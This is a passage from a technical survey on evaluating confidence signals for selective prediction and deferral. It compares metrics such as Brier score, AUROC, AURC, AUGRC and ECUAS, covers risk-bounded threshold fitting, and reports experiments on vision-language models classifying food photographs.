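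where $c$ is the weight on answering a wrong prediction and $1-c$ the weight on deferring a correct one. The factor 2 makes the loss equal the plain rate of mistaken decisions when the weights are equal.

Chow's cost fits this form. Compared with deferring all the wrong predictions and no others, answering a wrong one adds $1-d$ to the cost and deferring a correct one adds $d$, so $c = 1-d$ and Chow's average cost is $d\,\pi_0 + \tfrac12 Q(t; 1-d)$. The term $d\,\pi_0$ is the same for every signal on the same predictions. All the results that follow depend on the strong assumption that all values of $c$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

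Suppose the system applies Chow's rule to the reported confidence by setting $t = c$, where $c$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It answers a wrong prediction with confidence $s$ whenever $c$ is below $s$, at a loss of $2c$, so its average loss is $\int_0^s 2c\,dc = s^2$. It defers a correct prediction with confidence $s$ whenever $c$ is above $s$, at a loss of $2(1-c)$, so its average loss is $\int_s^1 2(1-c)\,dc = (1-s)^2$. These are the squared differences between confidence and outcome, so the expected loss is the Brier score.

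**Thresholds from the fraction to defer.** A deployer may instead decide what fraction of inputs to defer and take the ones with the lowest confidence. If that fraction is random, with every value equally likely, the threshold is in effect the confidence of a randomly drawn prediction. With probability $\pi_0$ the drawn prediction is wrong. The system then defers half of the wrong predictions on average, and a share $1-\text{AUC}$ of the correct ones. With probability $\pi_1$ it is correct, and the system defers a share AUC of the wrong predictions and half of the correct ones. Adding up the mistaken decisions gives

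$$\pi_0\pi_1(1 - 2\,\text{AUC}) + \tfrac12.$$

If the deployer sets the deferred fraction equal to $c$, the constant falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the rest of the formula stays the same. In both cases the loss is linear in error-detection AUROC.

**The best threshold for each cost.** If predictions are grouped by confidence and group $k$ has accuracy $a_k$, the best decision is to answer the whole group when $a_k \ge c$. Chow's rule gives the same decision when the group's confidence equals $a_k$, so the expected loss is the Brier score after perfect recalibration, $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} a_k(1-a_k)$. This is the refinement loss, which equals Murphy's uncertainty minus resolution. Where accuracy falls as confidence rises, no single threshold can treat the groups separately, so they must be merged, as in isotonic regression, before the theorem applies.

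Signal A gives 0.90 to everything. When the system has to defer an exact fraction, it breaks ties at random. The expected losses for signals A, B and E are as follows.

| How the deployer sets the threshold | Expected loss equals | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.70 whatever the cost | Share of mistaken decisions | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Equal to $c$ | Brier score | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.075 |
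| Random fraction deferred | $\pi_0\pi_1(1-2\,\text{AUC})+\tfrac12$ | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Fraction $c$ deferred | $\pi_0\pi_1(1-2\,\text{AUC})+\tfrac13$ | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Best threshold for each $c$ | Refinement loss | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare the naive Bayes model and decision tree whose AUROC and Brier scores disagree, and show that which model is better depends on how the thresholds are set. With thresholds from the scores, the tree has the lower expected loss, 0.231 against 0.328. Naive Bayes has the lower loss when the deferred fraction (in their terms, the positive fraction) is set to $c$, 0.188 against 0.248, and when the best thresholds are used, 0.095 against 0.209.

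They recommend the Brier score if the model's scores are reliable probabilities. Otherwise, they recommend refinement loss when there are enough data to find good thresholds, and AUC when there are not. They consider the best-threshold case optimistic because the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next.

The recommendation of AUC does not apply well to deferral. With $d = 0.3$, deferring a fraction $c$ means deferring 70 of the 100 predictions to catch 10 errors, so even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.24 in the table, whereas a system that always answered would lose only 0.10. A deployer who can refit thresholds would never defer this way. The theorems support using refinement loss for such a deployer, and AUROC is at best a rough substitute for it.

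### Hand's objection to AUC

Hand (2009) had raised a more basic objection in *Measuring classifier performance*, where he showed that AUC, read as an average loss, applies different costs to different classifiers. The costs should be the same, since the harm of a mistake doesn't depend on which classifier made it.

His argument assumes that the deployer uses the best threshold $T$ for each $c$. At that threshold, the two kinds of loss balance at the margin, so $c\,\pi_0 f_0(T) = (1-c)\,\pi_1 f_1(T)$, where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the densities of the scores in the two classes. Solving for $c$ gives the share of class 1 among examples with score $T$, which in deferral is the accuracy of predictions with confidence $T$. Every threshold therefore corresponds to one cost. If the two costs are scaled to add up to 1, averaging the minimum loss over thresholds, each weighted by the share of predictions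 with that confidence, gives $2\pi_0\pi_1(1-\text{AUC})$. AUC is therefore an average loss over costs, but the weights on those costs come from the classifier's own scores.

The calibrated signals C and D from the previous section illustrate this. C scores 5 predictions at 0 and the other 95 at 0.947, and its AUROC is 0.75. D scores 60 at 1 and the other 40 at 0.75, and its AUROC is 0.83. In Hand's average, all of C's loss arises at $c = 0.947$, a deferral cost of about 0.05, and all of D's at $c = 0.75$, a deferral cost of 0.25. The two AUROCs therefore summarise losses at different deferral costs.

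The comparison changes when C and D have the same deferral penalty $d$. If $d$ is 0.05, the lowest achievable total loss is 5 for C and 2 for D. If $d$ is 0.25, it is 6.25 for C and 10 for D. D has the lower loss when $d$ is below 1/7, and C has the lower loss when $d$ is above it. D's higher AUROC does not indicate that the ranking depends on $d$.

Hand proposed the H measure, which fixes the weights in advance. Its default is a Beta(2,2) distribution for $c$, which peaks at equal costs and falls towards the extremes. He advised anyone who knows more about the costs to use their own distribution in addition to the default. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaces the default with Beta($\pi_1+1$, $\pi_0+1$) for classes of unequal size. With an error rate of 10%, and with "wrong" as Hand's class 0, that distribution peaks at $c = 0.9$, which corresponds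 to a deferral cost of 0.1 and suits rare errors better than a peak at 0.5.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming that the best threshold is used for every cost. They consider that assumption too optimistic, since users may not know the best threshold and it may not carry over to new data. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly drawn example, chosen without regard to the cost, the expected loss is still linear in AUC, but the weights no longer depend on the classifier. All costs count equally, as do all examples. They add that nobody disputes the reading of AUC as the probability of ranking a pair correctly.

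The reply is mathematically sound, but it defends AUC by assuming a deployer who ignores the cost. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure …?*, accept a version of it for screening and fraud detection, where investigators can look at only a certain proportion of cases. In those settings the threshold can reasonably differ between classifiers, and AUC is coherent. However, AUC weights every proportion equally, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate.

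That criticism applies fully to a review team that can check between 2% and 10% of outputs, because the team doesn't need to know how well a signal ranks cases when the system defers 80%. Hand and Anagnostopoulos note that if the proportion is known in advance, no average is necessary. The team can count the errors among the cases that would be deferred using each signal at that workload.

### ECUAS

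Estienne and colleagues want a metric that covers many deferral costs, as AURC does, but also penalises bad probabilities. They start from the expected cost of Chow's rule. For a single deferral cost $d$, this is a proper score, but it evaluates the confidence at only one threshold, as the table of B and E showed. So they integrate the expected cost over $d$, with weights proportional to $d^{\,n-1}$, and call the result ECUAS$_n$ (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems).

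Let $u$ be the reported probability of error, one minus the confidence. For every $d$ below $u$ the system defers and pays $d$. For every $d$ above $u$ it answers, and pays 1 if the answer is wrong. When there are very many possible answers, as in free text, the integral for one prediction is

$$C_n = \begin{cases} u + \ln(1/u)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{wrong}] & n = 0,\\[4pt] u^{n+1} + \dfrac{n+1}{n}\,(1-u^n)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{wrong}] & n > 0, \end{cases}$$

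and ECUAS$_n$ is its mean over the test set. Lower values are better. The choice of $n$ says which costs matter. With $n = 0$, low deferral costs get the most weight, and a wrong answer given with complete certainty makes the score infinite. Estienne and colleagues recommend this setting where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. As $n$ grows, the score approaches the ordinary error rate.

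With $n = 1$, all deferral costs count equally. A correct prediction with confidence $s$ scores $(1-s)^2$ and a wrong one scores $1 + s^2$, so ECUAS$_1$ is the Brier score plus the error rate. The published results agree up to rounding. For Qwen3.5 9B with sequence probabilities as the signal, the error rate of 0.251 and the Brier score of 0.132 add up to 0.383, and the reported ECUAS$_1$ is 0.382. This is the same result as the Brier theorem of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, with the cost of deferring the errors added back.

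Estienne and colleagues warn that comparing the AUROC of two systems that give different answers is like comparing two classifiers on different datasets, since a system may score higher only because its mistakes are easier to spot. Adding the error rate avoids this problem because the metric then measures the whole system. Two signals on identical predictions have the same error rate, so they differ only in the Brier part.

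They call it a "major flaw" that AURC doesn't change when uncertainty is over- or underestimated, as long as the ranking stays the same. Their clearest example is VGG19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100. Recalibration cut its ECE from 0.197 to 0.044 and its ECUAS$_0$ from 0.97 to 0.50, where 1 is the score of a system that always reports the overall class frequencies. Its AURC got slightly worse, rising from 0.082 to 0.092.

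The recalibration is a large gain for someone who applies Chow's rule to the classifier's raw numbers, and AURC does not reflect it. A deployer who fits the threshold on labelled data does not benefit, because the ranking was already usable and recalibration made it slightly worse. ECUAS$_0$ would still show costs halving, which would not happen for this deployer. The same is true of the invented signals. ECUAS$_0$ is 0.31 for B and 0.25 for E, but after refitting the two are equally good at every deferral cost. Even without refitting, E does worse than B at $d = 0.3$, with a cost of 10 compared with 3.

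Estienne and colleagues concede this in their limitations, writing that the metrics may not be appropriate if the user sets the threshold empirically and does not need interpretable uncertainty. AURC's insensitivity to scale is therefore an advantage for such users and a flaw for others.

Their second example is less clear. On 455 trivia questions with hand-checked answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had nearly the same AURC with verbalized confidence (0.024) as with sequence probabilities (0.025), but a much worse ECUAS$_0$ (0.462 against 0.272). The verbalized version also had a lower AUROC (0.853 against 0.891), but it made slightly fewer errors, which probably explains why its AURC was no worse. The AURC values in this comparison should be treated with some caution. For Ministral 3 8B with verbalized confidence, the table lists an AURC of 0.673 at an error rate of 0.231, but the highest possible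 AURC at that error rate, with every wrong answer ranked first, is about 0.57.

### Who needs a readable probability

A deployer who refits thresholds has labelled data and controls the program that applies the thresholds. Many users of confidence values have neither, and they are the main reason to calibrate those values.

A person reading an answer is one example. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check correct ones that sound hesitant. In law, language models have invented case citations and court decisions without any sign of doubt. A lawyer has no labelled set of earlier citations to work out that, say, the model is right only 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence.

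The lawyer also can't assume that the developer has calibrated the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before instruction tuning and training on human feedback, and less well calibrated afterwards. Part of their evidence is OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which is too old to show whether this is true of current models, but it is a reason to check.

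Software that combines confidence values also needs them to be calibrated. If an agent carries out three steps with independent errors and reports a confidence of 0.95 for each, the chance that all three are right should be 0.86, but it is only 0.61 if the real accuracy of each step is 0.85. A ranking doesn't provide the probabilities needed for this calculation, and fitting a threshold for the whole chain would require labelled runs of every combination of steps the agent might use.

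Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extend the argument to research practices such as using one model to grade another, generating training data and filtering datasets by confidence. The argument only partly holds for these practices. A filter that keeps the 10% of examples with the highest confidence depends only on how the examples are ranked, so inflated confidence values would not change what it keeps. The values themselves matter if the filter instead keeps every example with confidence above 0.9.

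A third reason, which Estienne and colleagues rely on heavily, is that costs change. The right $d$ may differ between applications, users, or even individual inputs. A hospital might accept more deferrals on a quiet afternoon than during a night shift, and with calibrated confidence it only has to change $d$.

A deployer with labelled data can still use it to find a threshold for each new cost. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that choosing the best threshold for every cost is equivalent to recalibrating the scores with isotonic regression and then applying Chow's rule. A deployer who keeps a full list of costs and fitted thresholds therefore already has a recalibrated signal. Publishing that mapping with the model would also help users who have no labelled data, as long as their inputs resemble those used to fit it.

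## How an operating point is built from labelled data

To fit a threshold, a deployer needs predictions already marked right or wrong, on inputs that were not in the training data and that resemble those expected in use. The deployer sorts these predictions by confidence, highest first, and considers every place to cut the list, with the system answering everything above the cut and deferring everything below it. The deployer computes the coverage and selective risk at each cut, then picks the cut that suits the application and uses the confidence at that point as the threshold. Finally, the deployer checks the threshold, without changing it, on labelled predictions that were not used to choose it.

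Everything that produces the confidence has to stay fixed too. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses formal proofs to select answers to mathematics problems, gives a guarantee for the whole frozen pipeline, from generating candidate answers to the final selection. If the deployer changes the prompt or the program that parses the answer, the confidence signal changes and the threshold needs to be fitted again.

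Much of this literature calls the labelled predictions that determine the threshold a "calibration set". *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central "calibration problem" as choosing a threshold that meets a risk limit while answering as much as possible. In this sense, a deployer can calibrate a threshold on a signal whose confidence values are badly miscalibrated. To avoid confusion, the labelled predictions are called "fitting data" below.

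### Two signals with the same AUROC

Suppose two signals, F and G, rank the same ten predictions, of which seven are correct (C) and three are wrong (W). From highest to lowest confidence, F gives the order CCCCWCCWCW and G gives CCCWCCCCWW.

| Coverage | Selective risk with F | Selective risk with G |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
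| 70% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

There are 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. With F, the wrong prediction in fifth place outranks three correct ones and the wrong prediction in eighth place outranks one. With G, the wrong prediction in fourth place outranks four correct ones. Both signals therefore rank 17 pairs correctly and have the same AUROC, 17/21 or about 0.81, even though F is better at 40% coverage and G is better at 80%.

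These columns are the two risk–coverage curves. They do not rise steadily, which complicates the search for a threshold. With F, for example, selective risk falls from 20% to 14.3% as coverage grows from 50% to 70%, because the two extra predictions are correct.

Ties in confidence remove cuts from the table. If F gave the same confidence to the predictions in places four to seven, coverages of 40%, 50% and 60% would be unavailable.

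### Three ways to choose the cut

**A coverage or review budget.** If a review team can handle 20% of the inputs, the system has to answer the other 80%. At that coverage, G has half the selective risk of F. If the team can handle 60%, F is better. The deployer can set this threshold without labels, since it is the confidence below which 20% (or 60%) of recent inputs fall. They need labels only to estimate the resulting selective risk.

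To meet a **maximum selective risk**, the deployer chooses the cut with the highest coverage whose selective risk is within the limit. With a limit of 15%, F reaches 70% coverage and G reaches 80%. With a limit of 5%, F reaches 40% and G reaches 30%. F exceeds the 15% limit at 50% and 60% coverage but meets it again at 70%, so a search that increased coverage only until the first failure would miss the best cut in this sample.

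**Minimum expected cost.** With a cost of 1 for a wrong answer and $d$ for a deferral, as before, the deployer computes the total cost on the labelled data at every threshold and chooses the threshold with the lowest total.

| Rule | Result with F | Result with G |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 40% | 0% selective risk | 25% selective risk |
| Answer 80% | 25% selective risk | 12.5% selective risk |
| Selective risk at most 5% | 40% coverage | 30% coverage |
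| Selective risk at most 15% | 70% coverage | 80% coverage |
| Lowest cost, $d = 0.1$ | 0.6, at 40% coverage | 0.7, at 30% coverage |
| Lowest cost, $d = 0.3$ | 1.8, at 40% coverage | 1.6, at 80% coverage |

The two signals give the same loss when $d$ is 0.25. F gives a lower loss when $d$ is below 0.25, and G does when $d$ is between 0.25 and 1.

With labelled data, all three rules need only a ranking. Without labels, a deployer with calibrated confidence values can set the cost-based threshold with Chow's rule, and can estimate the selective risk at any threshold by averaging one minus the confidence over the answered inputs.

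### AURC and excess AURC

Researchers who compare signals for general use do not know which cut a future deployer will pick, so they average over all of them. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, defined AURC for $n$ predictions with distinct confidence values as the mean selective risk over the $n$ cuts:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{wrong predictions among the top } k}{k}.$$

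For F this is 0.128 and for G it is 0.141, so AURC prefers F.

A model with many errors has a high AURC no matter how good its confidence signal is. To correct for this, Geifman and colleagues subtract the AURC of the best possible ranking, which puts every correct prediction above every wrong one. For seven correct and three wrong predictions, the best value is 0.065, which leaves an excess AURC of 0.063 for F and 0.076 for G. With many predictions and an error rate $r$, the best value is close to $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. Their CIFAR-100 classifier had an error rate of 0.29, which gives a best value of 0.048.

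F has the lower AURC because AURC gives more weight to errors near the top of the list. A wrong prediction in place $t$ counts towards the selective risk at every cut from $t$ onwards, adding $1/t$ at the first cut, $1/(t+1)$ at the next, and so on. In a list of ten, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the AURC and an error in last place adds 0.010. G's error in fourth place adds 0.110, and F's in fifth place adds 0.085. The other errors offset only part of that difference.

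Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight of each error in AURC for very large samples. An error with higher confidence than a share $q$ of all predictions has weight $-\ln(1-q)$. The weight is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking, 2.3 at the edge of the top 10% and 4.6 at the edge of the top 1%, and it has no upper limit. The weights average 1, so AURC can be read as an error rate that counts confident errors more heavily. They also prove that the usual estimates of AURC are biased in small samples, although the bias disappears as the sample grows.

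### AUGRC and the objection to AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors because selective risk divides by the number of answered inputs. Selective risk is the right quantity for a patient who has received an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. For an average over all thresholds, Traub and colleagues prefer the generalized risk, which counts wrong answers as a share of *all* inputs, including deferred ones. It equals selective risk times coverage, and it never falls as coverage grows.

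The area under the generalized risk–coverage curve is the AUGRC. An error with a share $q$ of predictions below it now has weight $q$, which cannot exceed 1. The area depends only on accuracy and error-detection AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

For both F and G, this is $\tfrac{4}{21} \times 0.7 \times 0.3 + \tfrac12 \times 0.3^2 = 0.04 + 0.045 = 0.085$. Computing the area under the curve directly gives the same value if straight lines connect its points. A plain average over the ten cuts gives 0.100, and the difference comes from the small sample.

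Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that, of two randomly drawn predictions, either both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher confidence. That probability is twice the AUGRC. For F and G, it is 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. If one randomly drawn prediction sets the threshold, AUGRC is the chance that another random prediction is a wrong answer that the system would give, with ties counted as half.

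Two signals for identical predictions have the same accuracy, so by the formula AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as AUROC, and it gives F and G exactly the same score. AUGRC adds information when the predictions also differ, because it improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

AURC does not have that property. Signal H, with the order CCCCCWWCWC, has the same accuracy as G and a lower AUROC (16/21, or 0.76), but its AURC is better, at 0.134 compared with 0.141. Traub and colleagues regard such reversals as a defect. They found a real case on CIFAR-10 with two signals from differently trained networks. DG-Res is a score that the network learns for abstaining on an input, and MCD-PE measures how spread out the class probabilities are after averaging several runs with random parts of the network switched off. DG-Res came with higher accuracy and a better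 ranking, but MCD-PE had the better AURC. The main reason was a few very confident errors with DG-Res, out of 446 errors in total. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so a few labelling mistakes can decide a comparison by AURC.

They then used AUGRC to re-rank 13 signals on six image datasets, averaging the ranks over 500 resampled test sets. The top three changed on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10's original test set, DG-Res rose from eighth place to third and MCD-PE fell from fifth to seventh. But the signal, or tied signals, in first place stayed the same under both metrics on all six original test sets.

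The sensitivity to wrong labels is a good reason to distrust small differences in AURC. The argument from reversals is weaker. H makes no mistakes at 40% and 50% coverage, where G has selective risks of 25% and 20%, so a deployer who plans to answer only half the inputs should choose H despite its lower AUROC. Traub and colleagues do not dispute this. They recommend AUGRC for developing and benchmarking methods but still use selective risk at a fixed threshold for particular applications, and they suggest computing the area over only part of the curve when some coverages are irrelevant.

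Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, had already proposed a partial area for excess AURC. This area runs from the coverage equal to the model's accuracy, where a perfect ranking would defer all the errors and nothing else, to full coverage. They restricted the range because few deployments can discard more than half of their inputs. In their ImageNet results, excess AURC was 0.025 for the image classifier ViT and 0.041 for SwinTran, but the partial areas were almost equal, at 0.0065 for both.

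The partial area, which starts at 70% coverage, ranks G above F because F's selective risk at 80% coverage is twice G's. AURC ranks F above G, and AUGRC ranks them equally. The three metrics differ only in how much weight they give each part of the curve.

Ao and colleagues also recommend reporting the accuracy at the point where coverage equals overall accuracy, which they call the Trust Index. They are wrong to say that it captures calibration. They reason that a perfectly calibrated model would make no mistakes at that point, but Signal A from the earlier examples, which gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90, is perfectly calibrated and cannot remove its errors at any coverage above zero. Their own results are also evidence against the claim. Among the five training methods they compared on Tiny-ImageNet, the one with the lowest ECE (1.9%) had a slightly lower Trust Index than ordinary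 training (0.817 against 0.821), whose ECE was 3.8%.

### Why a target met on the fitting data can fail

The selective risk at a cut is estimated from a limited number of predictions, and the deployer picks the cut partly because its estimate came out low. If the true risk at a cut is exactly at the limit, the estimate will be below the limit in roughly half of all possible fitting sets. A rule that picks the cut with the highest coverage within the limit tends to choose such borderline cuts when their estimates are low by chance.

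An experiment in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows the size of this effect. Language models judged which of two texts people would prefer, and a verdict was correct if it matched the human preference. A judge gave its verdict only when its confidence reached a threshold fitted on 500 labelled comparisons. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the experiment used the lowest threshold that met the target on the fitting data, tested it on the remaining data, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. For summaries of Reddit posts, the target was 90% agreement with human preferences, and the threshold met it on the test data in only 47.5% of the splits. For chatbot answers, the target was 85%, and the threshold met it in 54.4% of the splits.

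Setting the confidence threshold equal to the target, without any fitting, was worse. GPT-4-turbo then succeeded in 42.0% of the splits on summaries, where the target was 90%, and in 0.1% on chatbot answers, where the target was 85%.

### Bounding the selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv replace the observed selective risk with an upper bound. Suppose that a cut accepts $a$ of the labelled predictions and $e$ of those are wrong. The bound $b$ is the solution of

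$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{a}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{a-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer errors if the true risk were $b$. Any higher risk would make a count that low less likely than $\delta$, a small number the deployer chooses in advance. If the cut is also fixed in advance, the true selective risk exceeds $b$ with probability at most $\delta$.

With $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound on the risk is 6.2% for two errors in 100 accepted predictions and 3.0% for no errors in 100. A deployer who wants to show that the risk is at most 1% needs at least 299 accepted predictions with no errors. F makes no errors at 40% coverage, but that is only four predictions, so the bound is 53%.

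Testing several thresholds raises the probability that at least one bound fails, so the procedure divides $\delta$ among the bounds. It first accepts the more confident half of the fitting data and computes the bound. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the remaining range each time. A set of $m$ predictions takes $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ steps, so each bound uses $\delta/\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$. For 128 predictions there are seven steps, which raises the bound for 100 accepted predictions without errors from 3.0% to 4.8%.

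Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on image classifiers with $\delta = 0.001$ and 38 combinations of dataset, network and target. The observed risk on the fitting data was a poor guarantee, since the risk on the test half was higher in 23 of the 38 cases. But the test risk never exceeded the bound. For CIFAR-100 with a target of 2%, the risk rose from 1.19% on the fitting data to 1.87% on the test half, against a bound of 1.97%, and meeting the target reduced coverage to 21%.

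Their proof sketch wrongly treats each cut as chosen before anyone saw the labels, when the search picks later cuts based on the errors at earlier ones. One repair is to divide $\delta$ among all the cuts the search could reach, which raises the bound for the 128 predictions from 4.8% to 7.5%. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* takes this approach with a grid of thresholds. It also offers a way to avoid the division, by choosing the rule on one labelled set and computing a single bound on another.

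Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing. They start at a high threshold and lower it in steps, using the full $\delta$ at every step, and stop as soon as the bound exceeds the target. The procedure can return an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Because the procedure ends at the first failure, it may stop early on a curve like F's that rises and then falls. It also has to start at a threshold that accepts enough predictions. With a target of 10% and $\delta = 0.1$, even a group without errors passes only if it has at least 22 members.

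*COIN* (2025), a question-answering method, uses the same kind of binomial bound and picks the most permissive threshold that passes. It relies on the error rate typically rising as the threshold admits less certain answers.

Jung and colleagues applied their procedure to a chain of three judges, in which Mistral-7B defers to GPT-3.5-turbo, which in turn defers to GPT-4-turbo. With $\delta = 0.1$, the fitted thresholds should meet the target at least 90% of the time.

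| Data and target agreement | Method | Coverage | Target met on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold that met the target | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Summaries, 90% | Chain of judges with a risk bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold that met the target | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Chain of judges with a risk bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

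The bound appears to barely reduce coverage, but the comparison also replaces one judge with three, so it does not isolate the effect of the bound. The success rates are still informative even though the models are old, because the failures come from sampling error, which would affect a newer judge equally.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some methods guarantee only that the error rate among answered inputs stays below the target on average over all the fitting sets that might have been drawn, so the thresholds from some fitting sets may give error rates above it. The guarantee from Geifman and El-Yaniv or from Jung and colleagues is more useful to a deployer, who fits a threshold once and then keeps using it.

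Even a guarantee that holds only on average is hard to obtain. Conformal risk control, a standard method for bounding average losses, assumes that the loss never changes direction as the threshold increases. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the method's finite-sample theorem cannot be applied directly to selective risk. The usual reformulation counts each answered error as $1-\alpha$ and each correct answer as $-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, and requires the total to be at most zero. This total goes up and down as the system answers more questions, which violates the assumption.

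The LEC method chooses the most permissive threshold at which the number of errors plus one is at most $\alpha$ times the number of answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which this rule misses its target even though the fitting data and the new data come from the same population.

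A simpler case shows how that can happen. Let the target be 10%, and let every prediction have a 20% chance of being wrong, whatever its confidence. No threshold can meet the target, so the system should defer everything. But the ten most confident predictions in the fitting data will all be correct in 10.7% of fitting sets, and LEC's rule then accepts at least those ten. The system's answers will then have an average error rate of 20%, twice the target. A binomial bound with $\delta = 0.05$ makes such accidents rare but does not rule them out. It would not pass any cut until 29 predictions in a row were correct, which has a probability of about 0.15%.

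Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a threshold shown on separate data to be safe with some margin, then limiting how far the fitted threshold can move beyond it. If the model answers half of the inputs at the starting threshold, with an error rate of 4%, and the target is 10%, the margin is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.03. With 1,000 observations, one of their two certificates then lets the search accept at most 33 more predictions. They report useful gains in coverage over the starting threshold on three question-answering benchmarks, but the threshold could move only a little where the margin was small.

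### The assumption about new data

All these guarantees assume that the new inputs resemble the fitting data. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that the labelled examples are independent draws from one population, and their bound covers the selective risk in that same population. The bound accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for users starting to ask harder questions or the deployer having collected labels from unusually easy cases. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by fitting the thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The thresholds still met their targets in over 90% of runs.

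The final check on fresh data is simpler than the fitting because the deployer tests only one threshold and can use the full $\delta$ for it. Suppose the frozen threshold accepts 400 fresh predictions and eight of them are wrong. The observed selective risk is 2%, and the upper bound at $\delta = 0.05$ is about 3.6%. If the limit was 3%, the check has not shown that the system meets it, and the deployer needs either more labels or a stricter threshold. If the deployer adjusts the threshold in response to this result, the fresh data becomes fitting data, and checking the new threshold requires another fresh set.

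## Experiments that compare signals on the same predictions

Signals A and B in the earlier example covered the same 100 predictions, so any difference between their scores came from the confidence values. Researchers can do the same in real experiments by having a model answer each question once, grading the answers, and computing two or more confidence signals for them. Accuracy and errors are then the same for every signal, so a higher AUROC can only mean that the signal ranks these particular answers better.

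A comparison between two models does not hold the predictions fixed, as Estienne and colleagues warned. Several of the studies below make comparisons both within a single model and between models, and only those within a single model isolate the effect of the signal.

### Food photographs

Two preprints by Ferdous (2026) use this design on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* tests Qwen2-VL-2B, which has about two billion parameters, and the similarly sized SmolVLM. *Bigger or Cheaper?* tests three versions of Qwen2-VL.

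Both experiments use 100 photographs of dishes from the public Food101 collection. The model sees a photograph and picks the dish from four options. Each model makes 1,900 predictions because each photograph appears in 19 conditions: unaltered, and at three severities each of JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and reduced resolution.

The prompt for Qwen2-VL asks for an answer on one line and a confidence from 0 to 100 on the next, which gives the verbalized confidence. The token-probability confidence is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. It leaves out the digits of the stated confidence, because including them would mix the two signals. (SmolVLM produced a readable number in only one of 15 trial runs, so there is nothing to compare for that model.)

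In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, the two signals of the 2B model at full precision scored as follows.

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.011 | 0.56 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.053 | 0.95 |

Someone who chose by ECE would pick the verbalized signal, which barely separates right from wrong answers. Ferdous explains that the model states a confidence of about 0.9 almost every time and is right about 90% of the time. The verbalized signal is therefore a real example of signal A, and Ferdous concludes that AUROC is the metric to use for such signals.

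The ECE of 0.011 in *Bigger or Cheaper?* also depends on the mix of photographs. In *Small Vision-Language Models*, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, regardless of accuracy. The ECE of the verbalized signal was 0.090 on unaltered images, where the model was underconfident, and 0.650 in the most severe low light, where it was badly overconfident. The average over the 19 conditions was 0.11, ten times as high as in *Bigger or Cheaper?*.

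The likely reason is that all 1,900 predictions were pooled into the same bins, so underconfidence on good images cancelled overconfidence on bad ones. Averaging the ECE over conditions could hardly give 0.011. Accuracy in severe low light was 0.60, so with a stated confidence of about 0.9, that condition alone would add 0.3/19, or 0.016, to the average. The AUROC values, however, are averages over conditions. The contrast between the two signals still holds, but the ECE would probably not be near 0.011 for a user whose photographs are all good or all bad.

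### A larger model and a compressed one

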